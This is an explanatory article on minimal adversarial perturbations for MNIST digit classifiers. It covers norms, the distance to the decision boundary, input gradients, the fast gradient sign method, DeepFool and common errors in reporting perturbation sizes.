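# Minimal Adversarial Perturbations on MNIST and the Distance to the Decision Boundary

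## What is the distance from a digit to the decision boundary?

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's answer. For an image, the perturbation adds a number to each pixel, and its size is the image's distance to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the classifier's two leading answers tie. Unlike accuracy, which counts correct answers on unmodified images, this distance measures how far a correct answer extends into the surrounding images. Finding it can take a lot of computation, so researchers often start with small images, usually from MNIST, a database of handwritten digits.

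### The images and the classifier

LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. The original scans were purely black and white. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, which introduced grey levels through smoothing, and centred it in a 28 × 28 field. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, most of which represent background.

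The files store each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255. LeCun and colleagues call 0 the white background and 255 the black ink, but most software displays light digits on a dark background. All sizes below are on a scale where pixel values are divided by 255, with 0 as black background and 1 as white ink. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so a study that measures only the first hundred uses only images from the easier half.

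A classifier for these images takes the 784 pixel values x and returns ten scores called logits, z₀(x) to z₉(x), one per digit. It predicts the digit with the highest logit. If k is the correct class and j is another class, the logit margin zₖ(x) − zⱼ(x) is positive when k has the higher logit, zero when the two are equal and negative when j has the higher logit. The decision boundary consists of the points where the two highest logits are equal.

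### The minimisation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posed the search for the smallest crossing as a minimisation problem for neural networks. In its untargeted form, where any wrong answer will do, the problem for an image x of class k is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to zⱼ(x + δ) ≥ zₖ(x + δ) for at least one class j ≠ k, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

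Here δ is the list of 784 changes and ‖δ‖ is its size under some norm. The targeted form fixes the wrong class t in advance. To reach t, the perturbed image must satisfy zₜ(x + δ) ≥ zⱼ(x + δ) for every other class j, not only for k. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines the untargeted distance as the minimum of the targeted distances over all the wrong labels, of which MNIST has nine. A targeted distance can therefore never be smaller than the untargeted one for the same image, and two papers that differ only in this choice will report different distances.

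For the Euclidean norm, Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, describes the solution as a projection of the image onto the nearest point of the region that the classifier assigns to another class. That point lies exactly on the boundary, where the prediction is a tie, so an attack adds a tiny extra step to break the tie. For the same reason, Bastani and colleagues define the distance as an infimum, the value that ever-smaller successful changes approach. Chan points out that too long an extra step may carry the image through the target region into a third class, or back into the original one.

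The condition on the pixels matters on MNIST because background pixels are exactly 0, so a legal perturbation can only brighten them. An attack that ignores the condition searches a larger set. The smallest perturbation in that set can only be equal or smaller, and the attack's result may not correspond to any image.

### Four norms and one scale

Researchers measure the size of δ in four ways. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change, though it is not strictly a norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

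The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms grow with the number of pixels, so comparing them with ℓ∞ requires dividing out that growth. The ℓ1 norm divided by 784 is the mean absolute change per pixel. The ℓ2 norm divided by 28, the square root of 784, is the root-mean-square change, which is the unit Szegedy and colleagues used. Multiplying any of these per-pixel figures by 255 converts it to grey levels, so a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels. The threshold of 20 levels that Bastani and colleagues chose is 0.078 of the pixel range. Saving the image in its original integer format rounds away changes below half a level, or about 0.002.

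Four artificial perturbations show how far the units can diverge:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Root-mean-square change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every pixel changes by 1/28 | 784 | 28 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 100 pixels change by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.013 |
| One pixel changes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.0013 |

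Three of the four rows have the same ℓ2 norm, but one is a faint haze over the whole picture and another is a single white dot. The dot has a mean absolute change of 0.0013, a root-mean-square change of 0.036, and a largest change equal to the full pixel range, so calling it "under 0.01 of the pixel range" is true only of the mean absolute change. For every perturbation, the mean absolute change is at most the root-mean-square change, which is at most the largest change (the ℓ∞ norm). A perturbation under 0.01 in ℓ∞ is therefore under 0.01 in the other two measures as well, but one under 0.01 in mean absolute change may not be under 0.01 in either of the others.

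These conversions apply to a given perturbation. The distance to the boundary is harder to convert, because the smallest perturbation in ℓ2 is generally not the smallest in ℓ∞, but it can still be bounded. If an image lies at ℓ2 distance d from the boundary, its ℓ∞ distance is between d/28 and d. For example, an ℓ2 distance of 1.4 implies an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.05.

Another convention divides the perturbation's ℓ2 norm by that of the image. Code in a DeepLearning.AI forum thread, *MNIST mean and std*, computes a mean pixel value of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 over the training set, which are enough to estimate the typical norm of an MNIST image. The mean of the squared pixel values is the squared mean plus the variance, 0.0171 + 0.0949 = 0.1120. Multiplying by 784 pixels gives 87.8, whose square root is about 9.4. Individual images vary around this value because, for example,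 a thin 1 has less ink than a broad 0. A perturbation with ℓ2 norm 1 is roughly 11% of the typical image's norm. The uniform change of 0.01 in the table is about 3%, or 0.03, which is three times its value in pixel units.

Normalisation also causes confusion. Many programs subtract 0.1307 from each pixel and divide by 0.3081 before the network receives the image. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between two images, but the division does, so a perturbation of 0.1 in normalised units is only 0.031 of the pixel range. Code that rescales pixels to between −1 and 1 doubles every distance.

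### Bounds from above and below

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the minimisation has no closed-form solution for a deep network. Researchers usually approach it with an iterative search, called a minimum-norm attack. If the attack finds a misclassified image, the size of its δ is an upper bound on the distance, since the attack may have missed a smaller change that also works. If it finds none, one may still exist, because the search itself may have failed.

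A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, which gives a lower bound on the distance. A failed proof is also uninformative, because a crude method can fail at sizes well below the true distance. If an attack succeeds with an ℓ∞ change of 0.03 and a certificate covers every change up to 0.01, the distance is between 0.01 and 0.03.

Treating an attack's result as the distance to the decision boundary has misled people. Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The new network looked more robust than the old one when measured with that same attack, but not when measured with a second algorithm that found closer adversarial examples, because the training had taught it to resist only the first algorithm's search procedure.

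Finding the exact distance requires a complete search. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complete verifiers, which always determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation size if they run to the end, from incomplete ones, which may return no verdict. Running a complete verifier at different sizes narrows down the distance, but only to within the spacing of the sizes tried, and time-outs can leave a wider gap.

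The data give an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary without an attack, because the boundary lies between a correctly classified digit and any correctly classified image of a different digit. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured how far 10,000 MNIST images are from the nearest image of another class. In ℓ2 these distances range from 3.03 to 10.18, or 0.11 to 0.36 as a root-mean-square change per pixel. In ℓ∞ they range from 0.88 to 1.00, because turning one digit into another almost always means changing some pixel from nearly black to nearly white.

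These figures limit how far any classifier can keep every MNIST image from its decision boundary. A classifier gives the image halfway between the closest pair in ℓ2 a single label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two digits. At least one of them therefore has a misclassified neighbour within 1.52. The same argument gives 0.44 in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues consider an ℓ∞ robustness of 0.3 a reasonable expectation on MNIST, which is below the 0.44 limit.

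### From one image to a whole test set

Every test image has its own distance, and a summary has to say something about 10,000 of them. The usual summary is robust accuracy at a chosen size ε: the share of images that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation up to ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed to treat robustness as a function of ε instead of fixing one value. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, the resulting robustness–perturbation curve is

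ρ(ε) = (number of test images whose distance exceeds ε) / (number of test images),

where an image that the network already misclassifies has distance zero. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and can only fall as ε grows. It crosses one half at the median distance, and the area beneath it equals the mean distance. Some authors plot one minus this quantity and call it robust error. Since attacks overestimate distances, a curve drawn from attack results lies on or above the true one, and a curve drawn from certificates lies on or below it.

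A single point on this curve discards most of the information. For example, the proportion of images with distances above 0.1 doesn't show whether the rest fail at 0.09 or at 0.001. Bastani and colleagues tried to fix this by using two numbers, the share of images whose distance is at most ε and the average distance among those images. The second number can distinguish between networks that fail equally often but at different average distances.

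The loss is worst when someone wants to know which of two networks is better. Risse and colleagues construct a toy example in which one classifier has a robust error of 0% at ε and 100% at 2ε, while the other has 50% at both, so the first looks better at ε and the second looks better at 2ε. They also prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first has lower robust error at every size on one list and the second at every size on the other.

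Rankings of real networks also change with the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same authors compared four networks that other researchers had trained for robustness in different ways. The one trained on adversarial examples had the lowest robust error of the four at an ℓ∞ size of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). In 2026, Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from a standard benchmark's reference value still shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2.

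The usual ℓ∞ thresholds for MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3, and networks can adapt to these values during training. Risse and colleagues plotted the curve of an MNIST network trained for ε = 0.1 and saw its slope change at roughly that size. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just past the threshold. Reporting robust accuracy only at 0.1 would overstate the network's robustness to larger perturbations.

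An average distance can overstate how far a typical image is from the decision boundary. Bosman and colleagues used a complete verifier on 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers and found that the ℓ∞ distances for 11 of them were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. The mean of such a distribution exceeds its median, so more than half of the images change class under a perturbation smaller than the average.

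*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) shows how sharply the curve can fall. Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed and ran a verifier on the first 100 test images. On average it certified 81.6% of the images at an ℓ∞ size of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. If these are pixel units, a difference of half a grey level is enough to make a network look fragile instead of fairly robust. The standard deviation across seeds at 0.007 was 28.9 percentage points, but because the curve is so steep, this corresponds to a shift in certified size of only about 0.001.

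Le and Cao's percentages are lower bounds on robust accuracy, because the verifier had five minutes per image and any image that timed out counted as uncertified. The steep fall may therefore reflect the verifier's limits as well as the position of the boundary. Le and Cao also normalised their images. If they used the usual mean and standard deviation and measured ε after normalising, their ε of 0.007 is about 0.002 of the pixel range.

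## How are the input gradient and the first step computed?

Most searches for the decision boundary start with the input gradient, 784 numbers that measure how fast a network's output changes as each pixel brightens. Dividing the logit margin by a suitable norm of the margin's gradient estimates the distance to the boundary. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier if the limits on pixel values are ignored, but for a network it is only a first guess and can be wrong by a factor of two even for a two-pixel image.

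### Backpropagation to the pixels

A network computes its logits in layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and, in many networks, applies ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output backward, multiplying by one layer's derivatives at a time. Training uses backpropagation to find the derivatives with respect to the weights. The input gradient is computed the same way, except that the weights stay fixed and the multiplication continues through the first layer to the pixels.

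A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand. Suppose it has only two classes, and the margin of the correct one over the other is

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.2) − 6·ReLU(x₂ − 0.6) − 0.1.

At the image (0.5, 0.5), the first hidden unit receives 0.8 and passes it on, while the second receives −0.1 and outputs zero. The margin is therefore 0.8 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the classification is correct.

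The backward pass starts with the output weights of the two units, 1 and −6. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the backward pass keeps the 1 and replaces the −6 with 0. The first unit weights the pixels by (1, 1) and the second by (0, 1), so the gradient is 1·(1, 1) + 0·(0, 1) = (1, 1). Darkening either pixel lowers the margin at the same rate. The second unit contributes nothing to this gradient, although it would lower the margin steeply if x₂ rose above 0.6.

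On MNIST the recipe is:

```
switch the network to evaluation mode and fix its weights
x = the image, with pixels between 0 and 1
z = network(standardise(x))                    # one forward pass
for each class j other than the correct class k:
    m[j] = z[k] - z[j]                         # logit margin
    v[j] = gradient of m[j] with respect to x  # one backward pass
```

This takes one forward pass and nine backward passes. Evaluation mode is necessary because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout, for instance, sets randomly chosen units to zero, so two passes over the same image would give different gradients. For this reason, the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) switches off the two dropout layers in its small convolutional MNIST network before attacking it.

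The recipe standardises the pixels inside the function it differentiates, so the gradient is per unit of pixel range. A quick check is to brighten one pixel by 0.001 and see whether the margin changes by about 0.001 times that pixel's gradient entry.

### Why the margin is safer than the loss

Many attacks differentiate the training loss instead of the margin. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Each probability is e raised to the class's logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all ten classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of this loss as

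(pₖ − 1)∇zₖ + Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ, with the sum over the wrong classes j.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − pₖ is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Substituting that gives

∇(−log pₖ) = Σ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇zₖ).

The bracketed term is the gradient of zⱼ − zₖ, the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The loss gradient is therefore the sum of these gradients over the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's probability.

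When the network classifies a digit confidently, the probabilities of the wrong classes are all tiny. If the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 10, every wrong class has a probability of about 0.000045, and the nine together contribute at most about 0.0004 times the largest lead gradient. At a difference of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds pₖ to exactly 1, so the ∇zₖ term becomes zero.

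Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network. With the original logits, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and an attack that took 100 gradient steps was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the same attack far more successful, although it doesn't change any predictions. The ratio of the margin to its gradient doesn't have this problem, because rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same constant.

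Maximising the loss can also lead an attack to choose the wrong image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example that adapts easily to ten classes. Suppose that on one perturbed image the model assigns the correct digit a probability just above 0.1 and the others about 0.1 each, so it still classifies the image correctly. On another, it assigns the correct digit just under 0.5 and a single wrong digit just over 0.5, so it misclassifies the image. The loss is about 2.3 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so an attack that maximises the loss would choose the first. The logit margin ranks them correctly, since it is positive for the first and negative for the second.

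### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier has logits zⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ is a list of 784 weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Let m be the margin of the correct class k over a wrong class j, and let v = wₖ − wⱼ. A perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly v·δ for any image, so to make the two classes tie, δ must satisfy v·δ = −m.

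Hölder's inequality gives a lower bound on the size of δ: |v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. Since |v·δ| has to equal m, ‖δ‖_p ≥ m / ‖v‖_q. For each norm there is a step that attains this bound, so the distance is exactly m / ‖v‖_q. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the formula for any number of classes, where the distance is the smallest of these quotients over all the wrong classes.

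| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of v | Smallest step to the tie |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight difference | change only the pixel with that difference, by −m/vᵢ |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of v | −m·v / ‖v‖₂² |
| ℓ∞ | sum of the absolute weight differences | −m·sign(v) / ‖v‖₁ |

The ℓ2 step is parallel to v, so pixels with large weight differences change the most. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, because once one pixel has changed by t, changing the others by t doesn't increase the norm. Chan derives the ℓ∞ step from Hölder's inequality because the usual method of setting derivatives to zero doesn't work when the norm isn't differentiable.

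Suppose all 784 weight differences have size 0.05, with any mixture of signs, and the margin is 1.5. The sum of the absolute differences is 39.2, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1.5/39.2 = 0.038 of the pixel range, or about ten grey levels. The Euclidean length of v is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, so the ℓ2 distance is 1.5/1.4 = 1.07. The ℓ2 step also moves every pixel by 0.038, so it is the same perturbation as the ℓ∞ step. The ℓ1 distance is 1.5/0.05 = 30. No single pixel can change by 30, but because the weight differences are equal in size, the total change needed is the same however it is spread across pixels. Moving 30 pixels from one limit of the range to the other is enough to reach the boundary.

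Concentrating the weight differences in fewer pixels, with the same Euclidean length, raises the ℓ∞ distance but leaves the ℓ2 distance unchanged. If 100 pixels have differences of 0.14 and the rest have none, the Euclidean length is still 1.4 and the ℓ2 distance is still 1.07. But the absolute differences now add up to only 14, so the ℓ∞ distance rises to 0.107, nearly three times its earlier value.

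Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If n weights have an average size a, changing every pixel by ε in the worst direction moves a weighted sum by ε·a·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In the example with equal weights, 784 changes worth 0.0019 each add up to the whole margin of 1.5. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

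### The first step on a network

A network's margin is nonlinear, but close to the image it is approximately m + v·δ, where v is now the margin's input gradient instead of a fixed difference of weights. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) puts this gradient into the linear formulas to get a step for each wrong class, then takes the shortest. The class with the shortest step may not be the one with the second-highest logit. For example, a class with margin 1 and a gradient of ℓ2 length 1 has an estimated distance of 1, while a class with margin 2 and a gradient of length 4 has an estimated distance of only 0.5.

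For the two-pixel network, the margin is 0.7 and the gradient (1, 1) has ℓ2 length √2, so the ℓ2 step has length 0.7/√2 = 0.495. It takes the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.15, 0.15). There the first hidden unit outputs 0.1, the second outputs 0, and the margin is 0, so the step lands on the boundary. The ℓ∞ step reaches the same point with a largest change of 0.35. In ℓ1 the formula gives a size of 0.7, but changing one pixel by that much would take it to −0.2, below black. Darkening x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by 0.2 has the same ℓ1 size and keeps both pixels within the allowed range.

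This step lands exactly on the boundary, but a shorter step in the opposite direction, along the gradient, also reaches it. Brightening both pixels together first raises the margin from 0.7 to 0.9. At (0.6, 0.6) the second hidden unit switches on and the margin starts to fall, reaching zero at (0.825, 0.825), an ℓ2 distance of 0.46. The true minimum distance is shorter still, at 0.255, but establishing it takes an exact calculation.

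The gradient depends only on the hidden units that are active at the starting image, so the step calculation leaves out any units that become active as the image changes. The estimate m/‖v‖ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. It becomes an upper bound only after applying the step and confirming that the label has changed.

### The fast gradient sign method

The best-known attack on image classifiers uses the ℓ∞ step with a length fixed in advance. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the training loss J near the image by J(x) + η·∇J(x), where η is the perturbation, and asked which η raises it most if no pixel may change by more than ε. Each pixel contributes its change times its derivative, so the best choice is to change every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign:

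η = ε·sign(∇J(x)).

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single backward pass, where the nine margins of the recipe need one each.

With two classes, the loss gradient is the gradient of the wrong class's lead multiplied by a positive probability, so it has the same signs as the linear ℓ∞ step. The method is therefore exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with two classes. No other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more, if we ignore the limits at black and white. With ten classes, the direction comes from the probability-weighted mixture and may not be the best one for any single wrong class. The sign discards the size of each derivative, so a small loss gradient doesn't shrink the step, but a pixel stays unchanged if its derivative has rounded to zero.

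On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 of the pixel range. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose hidden units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

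Averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped. The error was 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble. A shallow network of radial basis functions, which respond strongly only near a stored centre, had an error of 55.4%, but its average confidence on its mistakes was only 1.2%. Training a maxout network on such perturbed images lowered its error from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, a network can also resist a single step through gradient masking, which doesn't require its decision boundary to move.

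A change of 0.25 to every pixel is large. Its ℓ2 norm is 7, about three quarters of the norm of a typical MNIST image. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly binary and that people can easily read the perturbed digits. It is reasonable to expect a classifier to get these digits right too, but error rates at a single ε don't measure how close the decision boundary is. The formula also doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

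Inkawhich clips the perturbed pixels to the legal range and repeats the attack at several sizes. The tutorial's printed output for all 10,000 test images is:

| ε (share of the pixel range) | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 96.30% |
| 0.10 | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 77.93% |
| 0.20 | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | 32.54% |
| 0.30 | 16.54% |

The tutorial's commentary says accuracy falls to chance level (10%) at an ε between 0.25 and 0.30, which doesn't match these figures. At least 67% of the test images are within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 of this network's boundary, counting images misclassified from the start as distance zero. By interpolation between the rows, a single step leaves half of the images misclassified at an ε of about 0.21, so the true median distance is no larger than that and may well be much smaller. The 96.3% at ε = 0.05 is likewise only an upper limit on robust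 accuracy.

### Finding the crossing by doubling and bisection

A fixed ε overshoots on some images and falls short on others. It's better to keep the direction, called d here, and search for the length that just changes the label:

```
low, high = 0, 0.01
while the label at clip(x + high·d) is still correct:
    if high ≥ 1: stop, no crossing found
    low, high = high, 2·high
repeat 10 times:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
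    if the label at clip(x + mid·d) is correct: low = mid
    else: high = mid
measure clip(x + high·d) - x
```

Here d is the sign of the gradient, written as a list of +1s and −1s, and clip sets pixels below 0 to 0 and pixels above 1 to 1. The first loop doubles the step length until the label changes, and the second repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change. If the label changes at 0.038, the first loop tries 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and ten halvings then narrow the interval to 0.00002. This search takes 13 forward passes and no further gradients, and its result is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

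Bisection finds a crossing, but not always the first one. Along a straight line, the hidden units of a ReLU network switch on and off, and each switch changes the slope of the logits. The margin can therefore drop below zero and rise again, so the label goes from right to wrong and back to right. If this happens entirely between 0.02 and 0.04, both tests return the correct label and the doubling search misses the change. Clipping also changes the slope, since each pixel stops changing when it reaches black or white. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets the fast gradient sign method leaves some images correctly classified even at a very large ε.

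Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits of a maxout network for one image of a 4 while varying ε. The lines looked piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. This is encouraging for a line search, but the plot covers only one image and one network. A more careful search tests evenly spaced lengths and bisects the first interval in which the label changes, though it can still miss a range of wrong answers narrower than the spacing.

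The same problem affects accuracy tables. Inkawhich's code tests each ε separately, so an image that the network misclassifies at 0.10 but classifies correctly at 0.15 counts as correct at 0.15, even though a smaller perturbation has already fooled the network. An estimate of robust accuracy at 0.15 should count that image as a failure.

### Errors of scale

The easiest way to misreport the size of the perturbation is to report the multiplier of a raw gradient. If the program computes x − c·v, the ℓ2 size of the change is c times the length of v, and c alone has no meaning in pixel units. For the linear example with equal weights, c is 1.5/1.96 = 0.77, while the ℓ2 norm is 1.07 and the largest pixel change is 0.038. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but it raises the margin to 150 and the squared length of v to 19,600, so c falls to 0.0077. Someone who reported c would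 then claim a perturbation "under 0.01", although the altered image is the same as before.

Measuring in standardised pixels causes a smaller error, because 0.01 in those units is 0.003 of the pixel range. The gradient also changes, because the derivative with respect to a standardised pixel is 0.3081 times the derivative with respect to the original pixel. Inkawhich differentiates with respect to standardised pixels, which is harmless because the attack uses only the gradient's signs. The code then converts the image back to the range from 0 to 1, adds the perturbation, clips, and standardises again before passing the result to the network.

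A third error comes from processing images in batches. PyTorch and TensorFlow average the loss over a batch by default, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. In a batch of 128, a step proportional to the raw gradient is 128 times too short. Dividing the gradient by its length or taking its sign should cancel this factor, but can fail to do so in practice. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ImageNet classifiers with steps normalised this way. In the worst case, the success rate of a 32-step ℓ2 attack fell from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128.

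Redgrave and Crum attribute the effect to gradients that become too small for the computer's arithmetic, and it disappeared when they summed the loss instead of averaging it. They didn't test MNIST, but averaging is the default there too. In evaluation mode, each image's logits depend only on that image, so one backward pass through the summed margins gives each image's own gradient, not divided by the batch size.

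Clipping is the error most specific to MNIST, where most pixels start at exactly 0. In the linear example with equal weights, suppose 600 pixels are black and the ℓ∞ step would darken half of them. Those 300 pixels are already at 0, so they can't change. If the other 484 can move freely, a step of 0.038 removes only 0.93 of the margin of 1.5, and the clipped image is still correctly classified. The smallest valid ℓ∞ perturbation is 1.5/(484 × 0.05) = 0.062, about 1.6 times the formula's answer.

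Hein and Andriushchenko build the pixel limits into the calculation instead of clipping afterwards. In ℓ∞, every pixel moves by t in the direction that reduces the margin, or stops at its limit, and the algorithm finds the t at which the linearised margin reaches zero. In ℓ2, it multiplies the gradient by a factor, stops pixels at their limits, and finds the factor at which the resulting step brings the linearised margin to zero. In ℓ1, it takes the pixels in order of gradient size and moves each one fully to black or white until the linearised margin reaches zero, moving the last pixel only as far as needed. Each calculation takes little more computation than sorting the 784 pixels. The answer is exact for a linear classifier, but on a network the step may still miss the decision boundary, so they use a binary search to adjust how large a margin change the step aims for.

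Clipping also distorts the reported size of the perturbation. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that whenever clipping alters a pixel, the effective perturbation becomes smaller than intended, and that scaling it up to compensate causes more clipping. A binary search can find the right scale, but the paper gives a faster direct method that works for any p-norm.

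The simplest way to avoid overstating the size of a perturbation is to subtract the original image from the final one and measure the difference. The University of Toronto's teaching notebook *Adversarial Examples* starts from random noise and adjusts it over 1,000 steps, the way training adjusts weights, until the network classifies the image as a chosen wrong digit. It clips the sum of image and noise before classifying it, so negative noise on a black pixel doesn't change the image but still adds to the norm of the noise itself.

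## How do DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack shorten the step?

A single gradient step uses the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may be different where the step ends. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both recompute it as they move. DeepFool takes a few linear steps and stops once the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes thousands of small steps to minimize a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for failing to change the label. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports a mean perturbation ℓ2 norm of 1.97 for DeepFool and 1.40 for the Carlini–Wagner attack on one MNIST network. The Carlini–Wagner attack computed about 550 times as many gradients.

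### DeepFool's repeated linear steps

DeepFool begins with the step that would be exact for a linear classifier. If the label hasn't changed where that step lands, it recomputes the nine logit margins and their gradients there and takes another. For an image x of class k, the ℓ2 version is:

```
r = 0
while the label at x + 1.02·r is still k:
    y = x + r
    for each class j other than k:
        m[j] = z[k](y) - z[j](y)             # logit margin at y
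        v[j] = gradient of m[j] at y
    j = the class with the smallest |m[j]| / ‖v[j]‖₂
    r = r - m[j]·v[j] / ‖v[j]‖₂²
return 1.02·r
```

DeepFool linearises the margin m[j] between the current class and each of the nine other classes. Each linearised margin is zero on a plane, and each step goes to the nearest of these nine planes. The ℓ∞ version picks the class j with the smallest |m[j]| / ‖v[j]‖₁, where v[j] is the gradient of m[j], and subtracts m[j]·sign(v[j]) / ‖v[j]‖₁ from the image.

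The factor 1.02 adds a small overshoot because the steps can approach the decision boundary without ever crossing it. Suppose the margin for two pixels is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 0.1, and the image is (0.8, 0.4), where the margin is 0.22. The first step has length 0.246 and reaches (0.69, 0.18), where the margin is still 0.024. The second reaches (0.681, 0.147), where the margin is 0.0003. Further steps would shrink the margin without making it negative, but lengthening the perturbation by 2%, to an ℓ2 norm of 0.285, changes the label. The published pseudocode tests the label before the overshoot and lengthens the perturbation only at the end, so on this example it would loop until rounding error ended it.

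Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two MNIST networks, a small convolutional one called LeNet and a fully connected one with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units. They divided each perturbation's ℓ2 norm by that of its image. Multiplying by the typical image norm of 9.4 gives approximate sizes in pixel units:

| | LeNet | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1% | 1.7% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 as a share of the image's norm | 0.20 | 0.11 |
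| DeepFool, approximate ℓ2 norm | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool, approximate root-mean-square change | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ as a share of the brightest pixel | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| L-BFGS penalty method, ℓ2 as a share of the image's norm | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Time per image, DeepFool | 110 ms | 50 ms |
| Time per image, L-BFGS penalty method | over 4 s | over 2 s |

DeepFool was much faster than the older penalty method and found slightly smaller perturbations, usually in fewer than three steps. The paper reports that the fast gradient sign method needed perturbations several times larger than DeepFool's, with relative ℓ2 norms of 1.0 and 0.39. That comparison favours DeepFool, because the experiment used a single ε for the sign method across the whole test set, chosen so that 90% of images changed class, and this ε was larger than many images needed.

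DeepFool does not constrain pixels to values between 0 and 1. As *MiniFool* (2025) points out, the algorithm can produce negative pixel values if they shorten the perturbation, so an unclipped result is not a valid upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

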